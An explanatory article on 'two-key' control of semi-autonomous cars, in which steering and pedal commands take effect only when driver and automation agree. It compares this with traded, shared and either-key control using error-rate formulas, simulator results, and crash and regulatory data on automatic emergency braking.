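# Two-key control for semi-autonomous cars: acting only when driver and machine agree

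## What two-key control of a car means

Two-key control is a rule for a car that a human and an automated system (the machine) drive together. A command takes effect only if both support it, which makes the rule a logical AND. To change lanes on a motorway, for example, the driver signals and begins to turn the wheel. The machine detects this and checks whether the next lane is free. If it is, the car moves over. If a faster car is coming up from behind in that lane, the machine does not support the move and the car stays in its lane. The car also stays in its lane if the machine finds a gap but the driver does not want to take it.

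No standard design is called two-key control, so the evidence comes from similar systems: experiments in which a machine stops or resists a driver's lane change, steering systems that the driver and machine control together, and production features that carry out a manoeuvre only after the driver approves it. Most of these apply the two-key rule to a single action or in a weaker form. Conclusions about a car controlled entirely by this rule are therefore extrapolated from these partial examples.

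### The two-person rule

The image of two keys comes from nuclear weapons. In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the "Two-Person Concept" is meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. Beyond being present, both people must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly.

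The best-known case of two-key control is the launch of a Minuteman missile. Two officers each turned a key in their own console at the same moment. The switches were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so that one person could not turn both. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

Two-key control of a car, like other two-key systems, requires both parties to be competent. A machine that cannot detect a motorcycle in the next lane cannot check whether a lane change is safe, and a driver who approves every proposal without looking isn't checking either.

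Under two-key control, refusing to act is safer with a missile than with a car. If one officer doesn't turn the key, the missile stays in its silo, which is the right outcome on any ordinary day. But a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres every second and keeps moving without a new command, and holding its lane and speed can be the wrong action. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese text on whether machines can prevent accidents from human error, gives an example in which the machine locks the steering to prevent a lane change because a car is approaching from behind on the right. A tanker full of petrol directly ahead then brakes so suddenly that even full braking will not avoid a collision. Swerving may be the best option left, but the machine has ruled it out.

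The contrast with missiles is imperfect, because a launch crew can also fail by doing nothing. In *The myth of the big red button*, officers Wiese interviewed at a US missile base distinguish "nuclear surety", the ability to prevent any launch without the president's orders, from "positive control", the ability to launch when the order comes. The voting system serves both. One crew cannot launch alone, but several crews together can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch, so the missile force does not use a pure AND. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this tension to US senators in 2017 as the "always-never dilemma", in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). The weapons must always be usable on a valid order and never usable without one, and measures that strengthen one side can weaken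 the other.

Cars face the same dilemma with less time to resolve it. The Air Force lets its personnel depart from the Two-Person Concept when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, and someone on the spot can decide that such an emergency exists. A road emergency may be over in two seconds, so any exception has to be designed into the car before it leaves the factory. The design also needs a way to resolve deadlock, in which driver and machine block each other and a needed action isn't taken.

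### Where the rule sits among the levels of automation

Engineers usually sort automated cars by a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out its six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). At Level 1, the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both while the human watches the road and intervenes, which is called supervised automation. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), discusses such systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Professional.

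From Level 3 upwards, the system does the driving. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety agency, describes levels up to 2 as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the human must be available to take over on request, and at Levels 4 and 5 "system drives, you ride". A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. Cars at these two levels count as driverless here because no human has to stand ready to take over, which means that no human holds a key.

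Two-key control has no SAE level of its own. SAE defines its levels by the role each party plays in sustained driving, not by whose agreement a command needs. It leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because they intervene only for a moment. By that reasoning, a machine that only blocked an occasional bad lane change would not count as driving automation. But the same two-key rule could also govern lane changes in a Level 2 car that steers itself all day.

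### Four ways to combine two drivers

The research literature mostly discusses two arrangements, traded and shared control. Both terms go back to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes their definitions and applies them to cars. In traded control, human and computer work on the same task at different times. For example, a driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, and later takes the pedals back. In shared control, both work on the same task at the same time. The usual example is a steering wheel with a motor that adds a gentle turning force, so the driver feels where the machine is steering and can follow or resist.

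Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above suggest. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, found no standard definition of shared control. They favour a strict one, in which human and machine act continuously on the same specific task and either could do it alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warning lights, which leave the whole action to the human, and anti-lock brakes, which do what no driver could do by foot.

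Where no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels (steer-by-wire), a computer can share control by blending the two commands. Marcano and colleagues write the blend as

u = λu_a + (1 − λ)u_d

where u_d is the driver's command, u_a is the machine's, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the machine's share of authority. Suppose the driver turns for a steering angle of 10 degrees, the machine's command is 0 degrees because the next lane is occupied, and λ is 0.5. The result is 5 degrees. The car drifts towards the occupied lane at half the angle, which matches neither command. A weighted average is a compromise, and for a yes-or-no question such as whether to enter a lane, a compromise can be worse than either answer.

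Two-key control avoids the compromise by making the decision a yes or a no. Its opposite, the either-key rule, does the same, but it is a logical OR, so one party's command is enough. Automatic emergency braking comes close to an either-key rule because the driver can brake, and if the driver does not, the machine brakes without the driver's agreement. De Winter and colleagues class this braking as a form of traded control in which the automation switches itself on and overrides the human.

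The rules are easiest to compare by applying each to the same two events. In the first, the driver steers towards an occupied lane while the machine commands the car to stay in its lane. In the second, the car ahead brakes hard and the machine commands the car to brake, but the driver does nothing.

| Rule | Driver steers towards an occupied lane | Car ahead brakes, driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
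| Traded control, driver in charge | Car changes lane | Car does not brake |
| Traded control, machine in charge | Car stays in lane unless the driver takes over | Car brakes |
| Shared control, equal weights | Car turns at half the angle | Car brakes at half strength |
| Either-key rule | Car changes lane | Car brakes |
| Two-key control | Car stays in lane | Car does not brake |

Two-key control gives the right result only in the first event, and the either-key rule only in the second.

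A car can follow different control rules for different tasks. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver may share steering with the machine while the two trade control of speed. Similarly, a designer could require both keys for lane changes but let either the driver or the machine brake in an emergency.

The rule can also apply at different levels. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, distinguish sharing at the task level, where the human hands over whole subtasks, from sharing at the servo level, where human and machine commands to the steering or pedals are combined. A two-key rule at the task level needs one approval per manoeuvre. At the servo level, it has to compare two streams of steering angles or pedal positions many times a second. These will almost never be identical, so someone has to define how close they must be to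 count as agreement.

### Dangerous commands and missed actions

The two events in the table represent the two ways driving decisions go wrong. A dangerous command is an action that someone takes but should not have, such as a lane change into an occupied lane. A missed action is one that the situation required but nobody took in time, such as braking that comes too late or not at all.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, arrive at the same pair by sorting control actions into those the situation requires, those it merely allows, and those that are inappropriate and must not happen. They also ask whether the computer detects the driver performing the action. The driver needs help when the computer does not detect a required action, such as braking behind a rapidly slowing car, because the driver is distracted, for example, or when it detects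 an inappropriate one, such as starting to steer into the path of a faster vehicle. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls the first "omission-like" behaviour and the second "commission-like".

Much of what drivers do is allowable but not required. On an empty road, for example, a driver may overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it. A second key that blocks an allowable action wastes some time and irritates the driver, but one that blocks a required action can do serious harm. How often a two-key rule does harm therefore depends heavily on which actions the designer puts under it.

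Both errors can come from either party. If the machine misclassifies a safe scene as an emergency and brakes hard, it has issued a dangerous command, and Inagaki and Sheridan note that this may cause a rear-end collision. A driver can err without misjudging the situation, by running out of time to respond.

Requiring the driver and the machine to agree means fewer dangerous commands get through, but required actions fail more often because either party can block them. The size of each effect depends on how often each party errs and whether they tend to err at the same time.

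### Who proposes and who checks

A launch crew's two keys are alike, and the officers turn them at the same moment. In a car, either the driver or the machine nearly always acts first, and it matters which one does.

In one direction, the driver proposes an action and the machine checks it, as in the motorway example. As Inagaki and Sheridan describe it, the computer first looks for signs that the driver is about to act, such as the more frequent glances at the side mirror that can precede a lane change. It then checks whether the action fits the traffic. If it doesn't, the computer can warn the driver or intervene. Under hard protection, it cancels the driver's input for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, it makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still override it by applying more force.

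Only hard protection is two-key control in the strict sense. With soft protection, the driver can still act without the machine's agreement, though the machine makes it harder. Marcano and colleagues observe that in a car with a mechanical steering link and ordinary haptic assistance, the driver has final authority if he or she applies enough force. Giving the machine a real second key requires something stronger, and Inagaki's 2018 text describes two ways to do it. The machine can fix the steering so that it will not turn, or steer the road wheels to cancel whatever the driver does.

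In the other direction, the machine proposes a manoeuvre and the driver checks it. For example, the car finds a gap and offers a lane change, which it carries out only after the driver approves, for instance with the indicator stalk. Some production cars already offer this driver-confirmed manoeuvre. The driver is obliged to look before approving it.

When only the driver can propose actions, the car does nothing that the driver hasn't started, so if the driver fails to notice a stopped lorry, the machine has no command to check. When the machine can also propose actions, it can point out one that the driver has overlooked, but it must still wait for an answer. Inagaki and Sheridan object to relying on warnings because people need time to interpret a message and do not always respond to it. The same objection applies to the machine's proposals.

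The directions also differ in how well they fit the principle that the driver is in charge. Inagaki quotes the Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, under which every driver shall "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". A machine that proposes an action and waits for the driver to agree is consistent with that principle. Inagaki concedes that a machine that blocks the driver's own command does not fully comply with it, but he argues that human limits leave room for such intervention.

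## How requiring agreement changes the chance of each kind of error

Let f_h be the chance that the driver supports an action when it would be dangerous, and f_m the same chance for the machine. Let m_h be the chance that the driver fails to support an action when the situation requires it, and m_m the same chance for the machine.

The simplest calculation assumes that the driver's and the machine's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Real errors often coincide, for instance in fog, so requiring agreement blocks fewer dangerous commands than the formulas below predict.

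### The formulas and an example

Under two-key control, a dangerous command takes effect only if both parties wrongly support it. Its chance is the product of the two errors:

P(dangerous command) = f_h × f_m

A required action also needs support from both. The driver gives it with chance 1 − m_h and the machine with chance 1 − m_m, and in every other case the car misses the action:

P(missed action) = 1 − (1 − m_h)(1 − m_m)

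Multiplied out, this is m_h + m_m − m_h × m_m. When both errors are small, that is almost their sum.

The either-key rule does the reverse. One party's mistake is now enough to set off a dangerous command, but the car misses a required action only if both parties miss it:

P(dangerous command) = 1 − (1 − f_h)(1 − f_m)

P(missed action) = m_h × m_m

Suppose the driver supports 1% of dangerous actions and the machine 2%, and the driver misses 5% of required actions and the machine 10%. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the action and the road. Two-key control lets through 0.02% of dangerous actions (0.01 × 0.02) and misses 14.5% of required ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). The either-key rule misses only 0.5% of required actions (0.05 × 0.10) but lets through 2.98% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.99 × 0.98).

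| Who decides | Dangerous commands per 10,000 occasions when the action is dangerous | Missed actions per 10,000 occasions when the action is required |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 100 | 500 |
| Machine alone | 200 | 1,000 |
| Two-key control | 2 | 1,450 |
| Either-key rule | 298 | 50 |

Compared with the driver alone, two-key control divides dangerous commands by 50 and multiplies missed actions by about 3. In absolute numbers, though, it adds more missed actions than it prevents dangerous commands. Per 10,000 occasions of each sort, the machine's key stops 98 dangerous commands and blocks 950 required actions. This is because the driver already gave few dangerous commands, so the machine had few to stop, while it could wrongly block nearly every required action.

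### When the machine's key is worth having

Choosing a rule requires weighing each kind of error by the harm it does and by how often the occasion for it arises, because a simple count gives a missed motorway exit the same weight as a collision. Let P(danger) be the share of occasions on which an action would be dangerous and P(need) the share on which the situation requires it. Let C_d be the harm from a dangerous command and C_m the harm from a missed action.

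With the driver alone, the average cost per occasion is

P(danger) × f_h × C_d + P(need) × m_h × C_m

Adding the machine's key removes the dangerous commands that the driver would have given and the machine refuses. It adds the missed actions that the driver would have taken and the machine blocks. The key is therefore worth having if

P(danger) × f_h × (1 − f_m) × C_d > P(need) × (1 − m_h) × m_m × C_m

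In the example, f_h × (1 − f_m) is 0.0098 and (1 − m_h) × m_m is 0.095, almost ten times larger. If the two kinds of occasion were equally common and the two errors equally harmful, the driver would do better without needing the machine's agreement.

Refusing an ordinary lane change may make the driver miss an exit, but allowing a dangerous one may cause a crash at motorway speed. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 missed exits, requiring agreement is worthwhile as long as situations where a lane change is needed are no more than about 100 times as common as situations where one would be dangerous.

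The condition also shows that, with a fairly careful driver, improving the machine helps most when it reduces wrong refusals. Cutting these from 10% to 1% lowers the right-hand side from 0.095 to 0.0095, which makes the two sides nearly level even if both kinds of error are equally bad. Making the machine perfect at recognising danger would raise the left-hand side only from 0.0098 to 0.01.

It is hard to reduce both kinds of error at once, because reducing one tends to increase the other. A machine that refuses whenever its sensor readings are uncertain allows few dangerous commands but blocks many good ones, and a more permissive setting does the opposite. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to be conservative, accepting more false alarms to have fewer missed detections. They add that no single threshold will satisfy drivers who differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. A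 conservative threshold for a warning light causes some annoyance, but in a two-key system it stops the car from doing what the driver rightly wants.

The condition leaves out refusals of actions that the situation allows but does not require. Each refusal does little harm, but there are many of them, and a full comparison would add their combined harm to the right-hand side.

### When the driver fails to act

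The formulas above treat the driver's and machine's errors as plain numbers. Inagaki and Sheridan break the machine's part down further, asking what the machine has to detect to help and whether it should then warn the driver or act by itself. They work through two cases, called α and β.

In case α, the car ahead slows rapidly and the driver does not brake. The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. It only checks whether the driver is already responding if it has judged the situation unsafe. It can get either judgement wrong.

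In their notation, U is an unsafe situation and S a safe one, while A means that the driver is acting and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so P("U"|U) is the chance that the computer judges an unsafe situation to be unsafe. IA means that the driver initiates the action after a warning. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing the accident are

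Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The formulas differ only in the last factor, the chance that the driver responds properly. That chance can't exceed 1, so braking automatically is always at least as effective as warning. Suppose the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of inactive drivers, and 70% of drivers respond to the warning in time. Automatic braking then prevents 94% of the accidents and warning prevents 66%.

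If a machine needs the driver's agreement before it brakes, the formula for its chance of error is the same as for a warning. Both depend on the driver's attention, which has already failed in case α because the driver did not notice the car ahead.

The computer can also err in the other direction, by judging a safe situation to be unsafe. The chance of this is the same for both kinds of support:

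False warning or false braking: P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

A false warning annoys the driver and, if repeated, makes the driver distrust the system. False braking may cause a rear-end collision. A two-key rule would protect against false braking, since an attentive driver would refuse to brake when there is no hazard.

A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting harms a warning system more than it harms automatic braking, because the delay leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking can wait almost until the last moment at which braking still helps. A two-key brake would have to prompt the driver to agree early, when the danger is least certain, so it would prompt more often for dangers that never materialise.

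### When the driver acts wrongly

In case β, the driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane. The computer now works in the opposite order, checking the driver first and the traffic second. BO means that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. When the driver is acting and the situation is unsafe, the chances of preventing the accident are

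Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection again has no factor for the driver's response and is at least as effective as the other two. Here the most effective support is a second key, whereas in case α it was a machine that could act without the driver's agreement.

All three kinds of support have the same chance of opposing a safe lane change, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). When this mistake happens, only hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes.

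The same sensing fault can cause either kind of driving error. If the computer mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one, a system that brakes on its own issues a dangerous command, while a system that checks lane changes blocks a good lane change. To judge whether a false alarm is tolerable, an engineer must know which rule uses the alarm.

Detection is also harder in case β than in case α. Cars already register whether the driver is pressing the brake, so the computer will seldom misread the driver in case α. In case β it has to infer that the driver plans to change lanes, and it may infer a plan where there is none. Inagaki and Sheridan note that such a mistake often does no harm under hard or soft protection. A driver who doesn't want to turn the wheel won't feel the machine silently blocking it. A warning in the same situation would be audible and irritating.

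Hard protection, as modeled, differs from a strict logical AND because the machine blocks only what it has detected and judged unsafe. If it fails to detect that the driver is steering, the lane change goes ahead unchecked, so the machine's key is in effect turned by default. A stricter design would keep the car in its lane until the machine had confirmed that the next lane was free. That would let fewer dangerous lane changes through, but it would also block safe ones whenever a sensor was dirty or blinded.

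The formulas don't account for whether drivers will accept the rule. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers accepted automatic braking in case α well but did not fully accept hard protection in case β, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did.

### An experiment with obstacles that one party could not see

The formulas predict that two parties who each catch what the other misses will together miss much less than either would alone, if either can act without the other's agreement. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested this in a driving simulator by hiding some obstacles from the driver and others from the machine.

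Eleven people aged 23 to 40 steered a simulated military vehicle along a winding road at a constant 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour). Neither the driver nor the machine could change the speed, so they could avoid obstacles only by steering. Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline, each appearing when the vehicle was 40 metres, or about four seconds, away. In every run, the driver could not see two randomly chosen obstacles, and the machine could not detect another two. Both could detect the remaining six. The drivers knew these numbers but not which obstacles were affected.

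The participants drove three runs under each of three ways of sharing control:

- In "Active Safety", the driver steered, and the machine took over when it expected a collision. The motor on the steering wheel was strong enough to overpower the driver's hands.
- In "Autopilot", the machine steered, and the driver could press a button on the wheel to take over.
- In "Haptic Shared Control", both acted on the wheel the whole time, and the driver could relax to let the machine steer or tighten the grip to override it.

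The driver and the machine also each drove alone for comparison. Each hit every obstacle it could not detect and no others, which came to 20% of all obstacles in both cases. All three schemes for sharing control lowered this percentage.

| Scheme | Visible to both | Hidden from driver | Hidden from machine | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
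| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

At least one party could detect every obstacle, so a perfect either-key rule would have produced no hits. Half of the 38 hits occurred under Active Safety, with obstacles hidden from the driver. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that when the machine began to swerve, drivers were often unwilling to give up control because they saw an empty road and no reason to leave it. The designers had meant the machine to act alone, but the driver's grip worked as a second key. The experimenters point out that in a car with steer-by-wire, the machine could turn the road wheels without working against the driver's hands.

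Under Autopilot, drivers responded late when the machine failed to detect an obstacle, because they needed time to notice the failure and press the button. They nearly always avoided the obstacle, but on average the car was only 8.3 metres from it, less than a second's travel, by the time it was a metre off the centreline. Under Active Safety, where drivers were already steering, the average distance was 11 metres.

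Drivers also hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both parties could detect, although neither party had hit any such obstacle when alone. The AND and OR formulas don't account for these collisions because they assume that each party performs as well together as alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the second party to a back-seat driver who distracts and causes mistakes. Nine is a small number, but both parties could detect six in ten obstacles in the experiment, and on a real road the share would be far higher.

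The difference in total hits between the three schemes was not statistically significant (p = 0.398), so the experiment does not establish which one avoids the most collisions. The statistics do support the finding that Active Safety did worse than the other two on obstacles the driver could not see. Haptic Shared Control had the fewest hits, and its manoeuvres around the obstacles were significantly tighter than those of either alternative.

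None of the three schemes was two-key control, but the study's design makes it easy to calculate what would have happened if the car had left the centreline only when both driver and machine had detected the obstacle. This rule was not tested in driving. Out of every ten obstacles, the car would avoid the six that both could see and hit the other four, two hidden from the driver and two hidden from the machine. That is twice as many as either party hit alone, and about 22 times as many as under Haptic Shared Control.

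The formula for independent errors gives a slightly lower figure, 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, because it assumes the driver and machine sometimes miss the same obstacle. The experimenters never hid an obstacle from both, so the two miss rates added up to 0.4. In practice, a two-key car might fail to swerve for somewhat fewer than 4 in 10 obstacles, because a driver who knew that some were invisible might feel the machine's signal to swerve and agree without seeing the obstacle.

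However, the experiment tested only one side of the trade-off, because it counted obstacles hit and did not penalize needless swerves. On a road with oncoming traffic, a machine that swerves for a shadow may kill someone, and the second key is meant to let the driver block that swerve. The results therefore count against requiring agreement for an evasive action when the danger is real, but they do not measure how many false swerves the requirement would prevent. Faults were also far more frequent than in ordinary driving, and the drivers expected them.

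### Two keys to move off, one to brake

Together, the cost condition, Inagaki and Sheridan's cases and the obstacle experiment suggest choosing the rule separately for each action. The clearest contrast is between starting from a standstill and braking in an emergency.

A car waiting at the kerb is normally safe. If the machine wrongly refuses to let it go, the driver loses a few seconds. If the car wrongly moves, it may hit a cyclist or a child standing in front of the bumper. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary starts for every one that would be dangerous, and each wrong refusal delays the driver by ten seconds. With the example's error rates, the machine's key is worth having if preventing one such collision justifies about 11 days of accumulated waiting. Most people would accept that much waiting to prevent a serious injury, but not a car that refused one start in ten, so a usable system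 would need a much lower rate of wrong refusals than the example assumes.

In emergency braking, failing to act is a worse error than acting unnecessarily, because it can lead to a collision. Anything that makes the driver or the machine wait for the other adds to the number of collisions. An either-key rule, which lets either one brake alone, reduces collisions because the car fails to brake only when both fail to act.

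If moving off takes both keys and braking takes only one, either the driver or the machine can keep the car still or bring it to a stop. The two rules are opposites in logic, but both are meant to let the more cautious party prevail.

Caution is a poor guide where stopping is itself dangerous. A car stalled on a level crossing has to move, and a machine that refuses because it detects something in front of the bumper may be holding it in the path of a train. Hard braking on a clear motorway endangers the people behind. An either-key rule for braking is worthwhile only if the machine's authority prevents more harm than it causes:

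P(need) × m_h × (1 − m_m) × C_m > P(danger) × (1 − f_h) × f_m × C_d

Hard braking would be wrong at almost every moment of ordinary driving, so P(danger) is close to 1 and P(need) is tiny. At the 2% error rate of the earlier example, a machine that made one decision a second would brake hard by mistake about once every 50 seconds. A machine that can brake without the driver's agreement must have a false-braking rate many orders of magnitude lower.

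### Automatic emergency braking as a test

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) puts the either-key rule on public roads. NHTSA's definition also covers adding force when the driver is already braking.

The best figures on crashes prevented come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share safety data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million US vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

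Later in the year, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reported a 49.1% reduction in all crashes in which the equipped car struck the vehicle ahead, and a 55.3% reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries. AEB designed to detect pedestrians had a much smaller effect, cutting frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%.

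The data in both analyses show whether the system was fitted at the factory, but not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash. A more important limitation for two-key control is that every car with AEB also had a collision warning. Some crashes were avoided because the driver heard the warning and braked, which a two-key rule would also have allowed. The 49% is therefore the combined effect of the warning and automatic braking, which the studies do not separate.

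The partnership's lane-keeping results give a rough idea of the difference. Cars that only warned drivers drifting out of their lane showed no significant reduction in crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer of these crashes. The cars may have differed in other ways, and results for steering may not apply to braking, but the pattern is consistent with Inagaki and Sheridan's case α, in which a machine that acts does better than one that must get the driver to act.

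The machine still misses many hazards. When the American motoring organisation AAA tested four 2026 models, all four avoided collisions in standardised intersection scenarios, but three failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path (Automotive Fleet, *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention*, 2026). A driver in one of those three cars can still brake under the either-key rule, but under a strict two-key rule the car would keep going even with the driver's foot on the pedal, because the machine had not detected a reason to brake. This is reason enough not to make a driver's braking depend on the machine's agreement.

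US regulators want better automatic emergency braking (AEB), but it has been slower to arrive than they expected. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires AEB, pedestrian AEB and collision warnings on all new light vehicles. Carmakers already fit AEB to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary pledge, but its requirements are modest. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. The federal standard requires systems to avoid collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

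In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years longer than planned. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

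The dispute is partly about false braking. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 48 metres from 62. To avoid a stationary obstacle at the higher speed, the machine has to start braking when the obstacle is six times as far away. At that distance its sensors provide less information, and an attentive driver may be just about to brake or steer. Unless the sensors improve, a stricter standard could reduce missed actions but increase dangerous commands.

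How often AEB brakes for nothing is much less certain than how many crashes it prevents. In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA gives no rate and asks the public and the industry for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. An older count comes from an investigation of about 250,000 Freightliner trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, mentioned in Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*. There were 18 complaints that the brakes had come on without an obstacle, or about 7 per 100,000 trucks. This is not a rate of false activation, since drivers don't report every event and the count doesn't account for how far the trucks had driven.

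The PARTS figure does not settle the matter by itself either, because it covers only crashes in which the car with AEB hits the one ahead. If the car with AEB brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, that crash does not reduce the 49%. Of every 1,000 front-to-rear crashes that cars would cause without AEB, the system and its warnings prevent about 490, so false activations would have to cause about 490 crashes of similar severity to cancel that benefit. The complaints about the Freightliner trucks do not suggest harm on that scale, but a count of complaints cannot rule it out.

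Regulators in Japan also worried that drivers would pay less attention once the car could brake for them, which would raise m_h, the driver's own rate of missed actions. Inagaki (2011) describes how, partly because of this concern, carmakers there implemented automatic braking to reduce the damage in a collision rather than to avoid the collision.

The either-key rule misses m_h × m_m of the required actions. With the machine missing 10%, as in the example, the driver's miss rate would have to rise from 5% to 50% before the rule did as badly as the driver had done alone. Inagaki also doubted that drivers would rely so heavily on emergency braking, because they rarely see it work, it saves them only a few seconds of effort, and they have no time to correct it if it fails. This reasoning does not extend to a system that steers and keeps its distance all day, because hours of apparently faultless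 performance give the driver reason to relax.

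## Comparing steering and pedal commands: tolerances and filters

Two competent drivers taking the same bend may turn the wheel by different amounts, say 12.3 and 13.1 degrees, and both get round it. A two-key rule therefore has to define how close the driver's and the machine's steering and pedal commands must be to count as agreement.

### A tolerance for agreement

The simplest definition is a tolerance. If u_h is the driver's command, u_m the machine's, and ε the largest difference that still counts as agreement, the two agree when

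|u_h − u_m| ≤ ε

When the test passes, the car must still carry out a single command. If it uses the driver's command, the steering feels normal and the machine only checks. If it uses the average of the two, random errors partly cancel (by about 29% if they are independent and equally large), but the driver may notice that the car doesn't quite follow the wheel. With pedals, the car can also use the more cautious command. The choice matters little when ε is small, because none of these outputs is further than ε from either command.

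The faster the car is moving, the smaller ε should be. A car might have 2.7 metres between its axles and a steering wheel that turns 15 degrees for every degree at the road wheels. In a simple model that ignores tyre slip, a difference of one degree at the steering wheel, held for two seconds, moves this car sideways by 2 centimetres at 5 metres per second and by 78 centimetres at 30 metres per second. That difference is negligible in a car park, but on a motorway it takes the car from the middle of its lane almost to the line.

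A designer can allow for this by setting the tolerance as a sideways acceleration and converting it to a steering-wheel angle at each speed. A tolerance of 0.2 metres per second squared lets the two angles differ by about 19 degrees at 5 metres per second, but by only half a degree at 30 metres per second. Drivers constantly make small corrections, so at motorway speed a test on the momentary angle would often fail because of these corrections alone.

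*A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform* (Naser, Dorhout and colleagues) describes a 2015 Toyota Prius that engineers at MIT converted so that a computer could read the driver's steering and pedal signals and replace them before they reached the car's control units. In "parallel autonomy", the human drives while a complete automated driving system runs in the background. If the driver's steering-wheel angle differs from the system's recommendation by more than a set tolerance, the system takes over until the car is again steering towards the planned path.

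The speed test in the same car sets only an upper limit. The machine surrounds the planned path with a safety zone that grows with the square of the car's speed. When an obstacle enters the zone, the machine calculates the speed at which the zone would just reach the obstacle, and the driver may not exceed that speed.

On closed tracks, the machine took over when the driver turned the wheel too far or exceeded the calculated speed. These demonstrations were at low speed, and in the speed test that Naser and colleagues plot, the car stayed below about 3.5 metres per second (13 kilometres per hour). They left user studies and statistical analysis for later. The car departs from strict two-key control because, when driver and machine disagree, the machine takes over the steering instead of only blocking the driver's command.

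### Taking the more cautious command

For the pedals, a designer can do without ε. If positive numbers stand for speeding up and negative ones for braking, the car can carry out the lower of the two accelerations:

a = min(a_h, a_m)

| Situation | Driver asks for (m/s²) | Machine asks for (m/s²) | Car does (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to speed up | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Machine detects a cyclist in front of a waiting car | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
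| Driver has not noticed a stopped lorry | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Machine has not detected a child at the kerb | −3 | +0.5 | −3 |

The car speeds up only if both the driver and the machine ask for it, and it brakes if either does. One line of arithmetic is enough to require two keys to move off and one to brake, the combination favoured by the relative harm of the two errors. The car's acceleration also never jumps at a threshold, because a small change in either party's request changes it by no more than the same amount.

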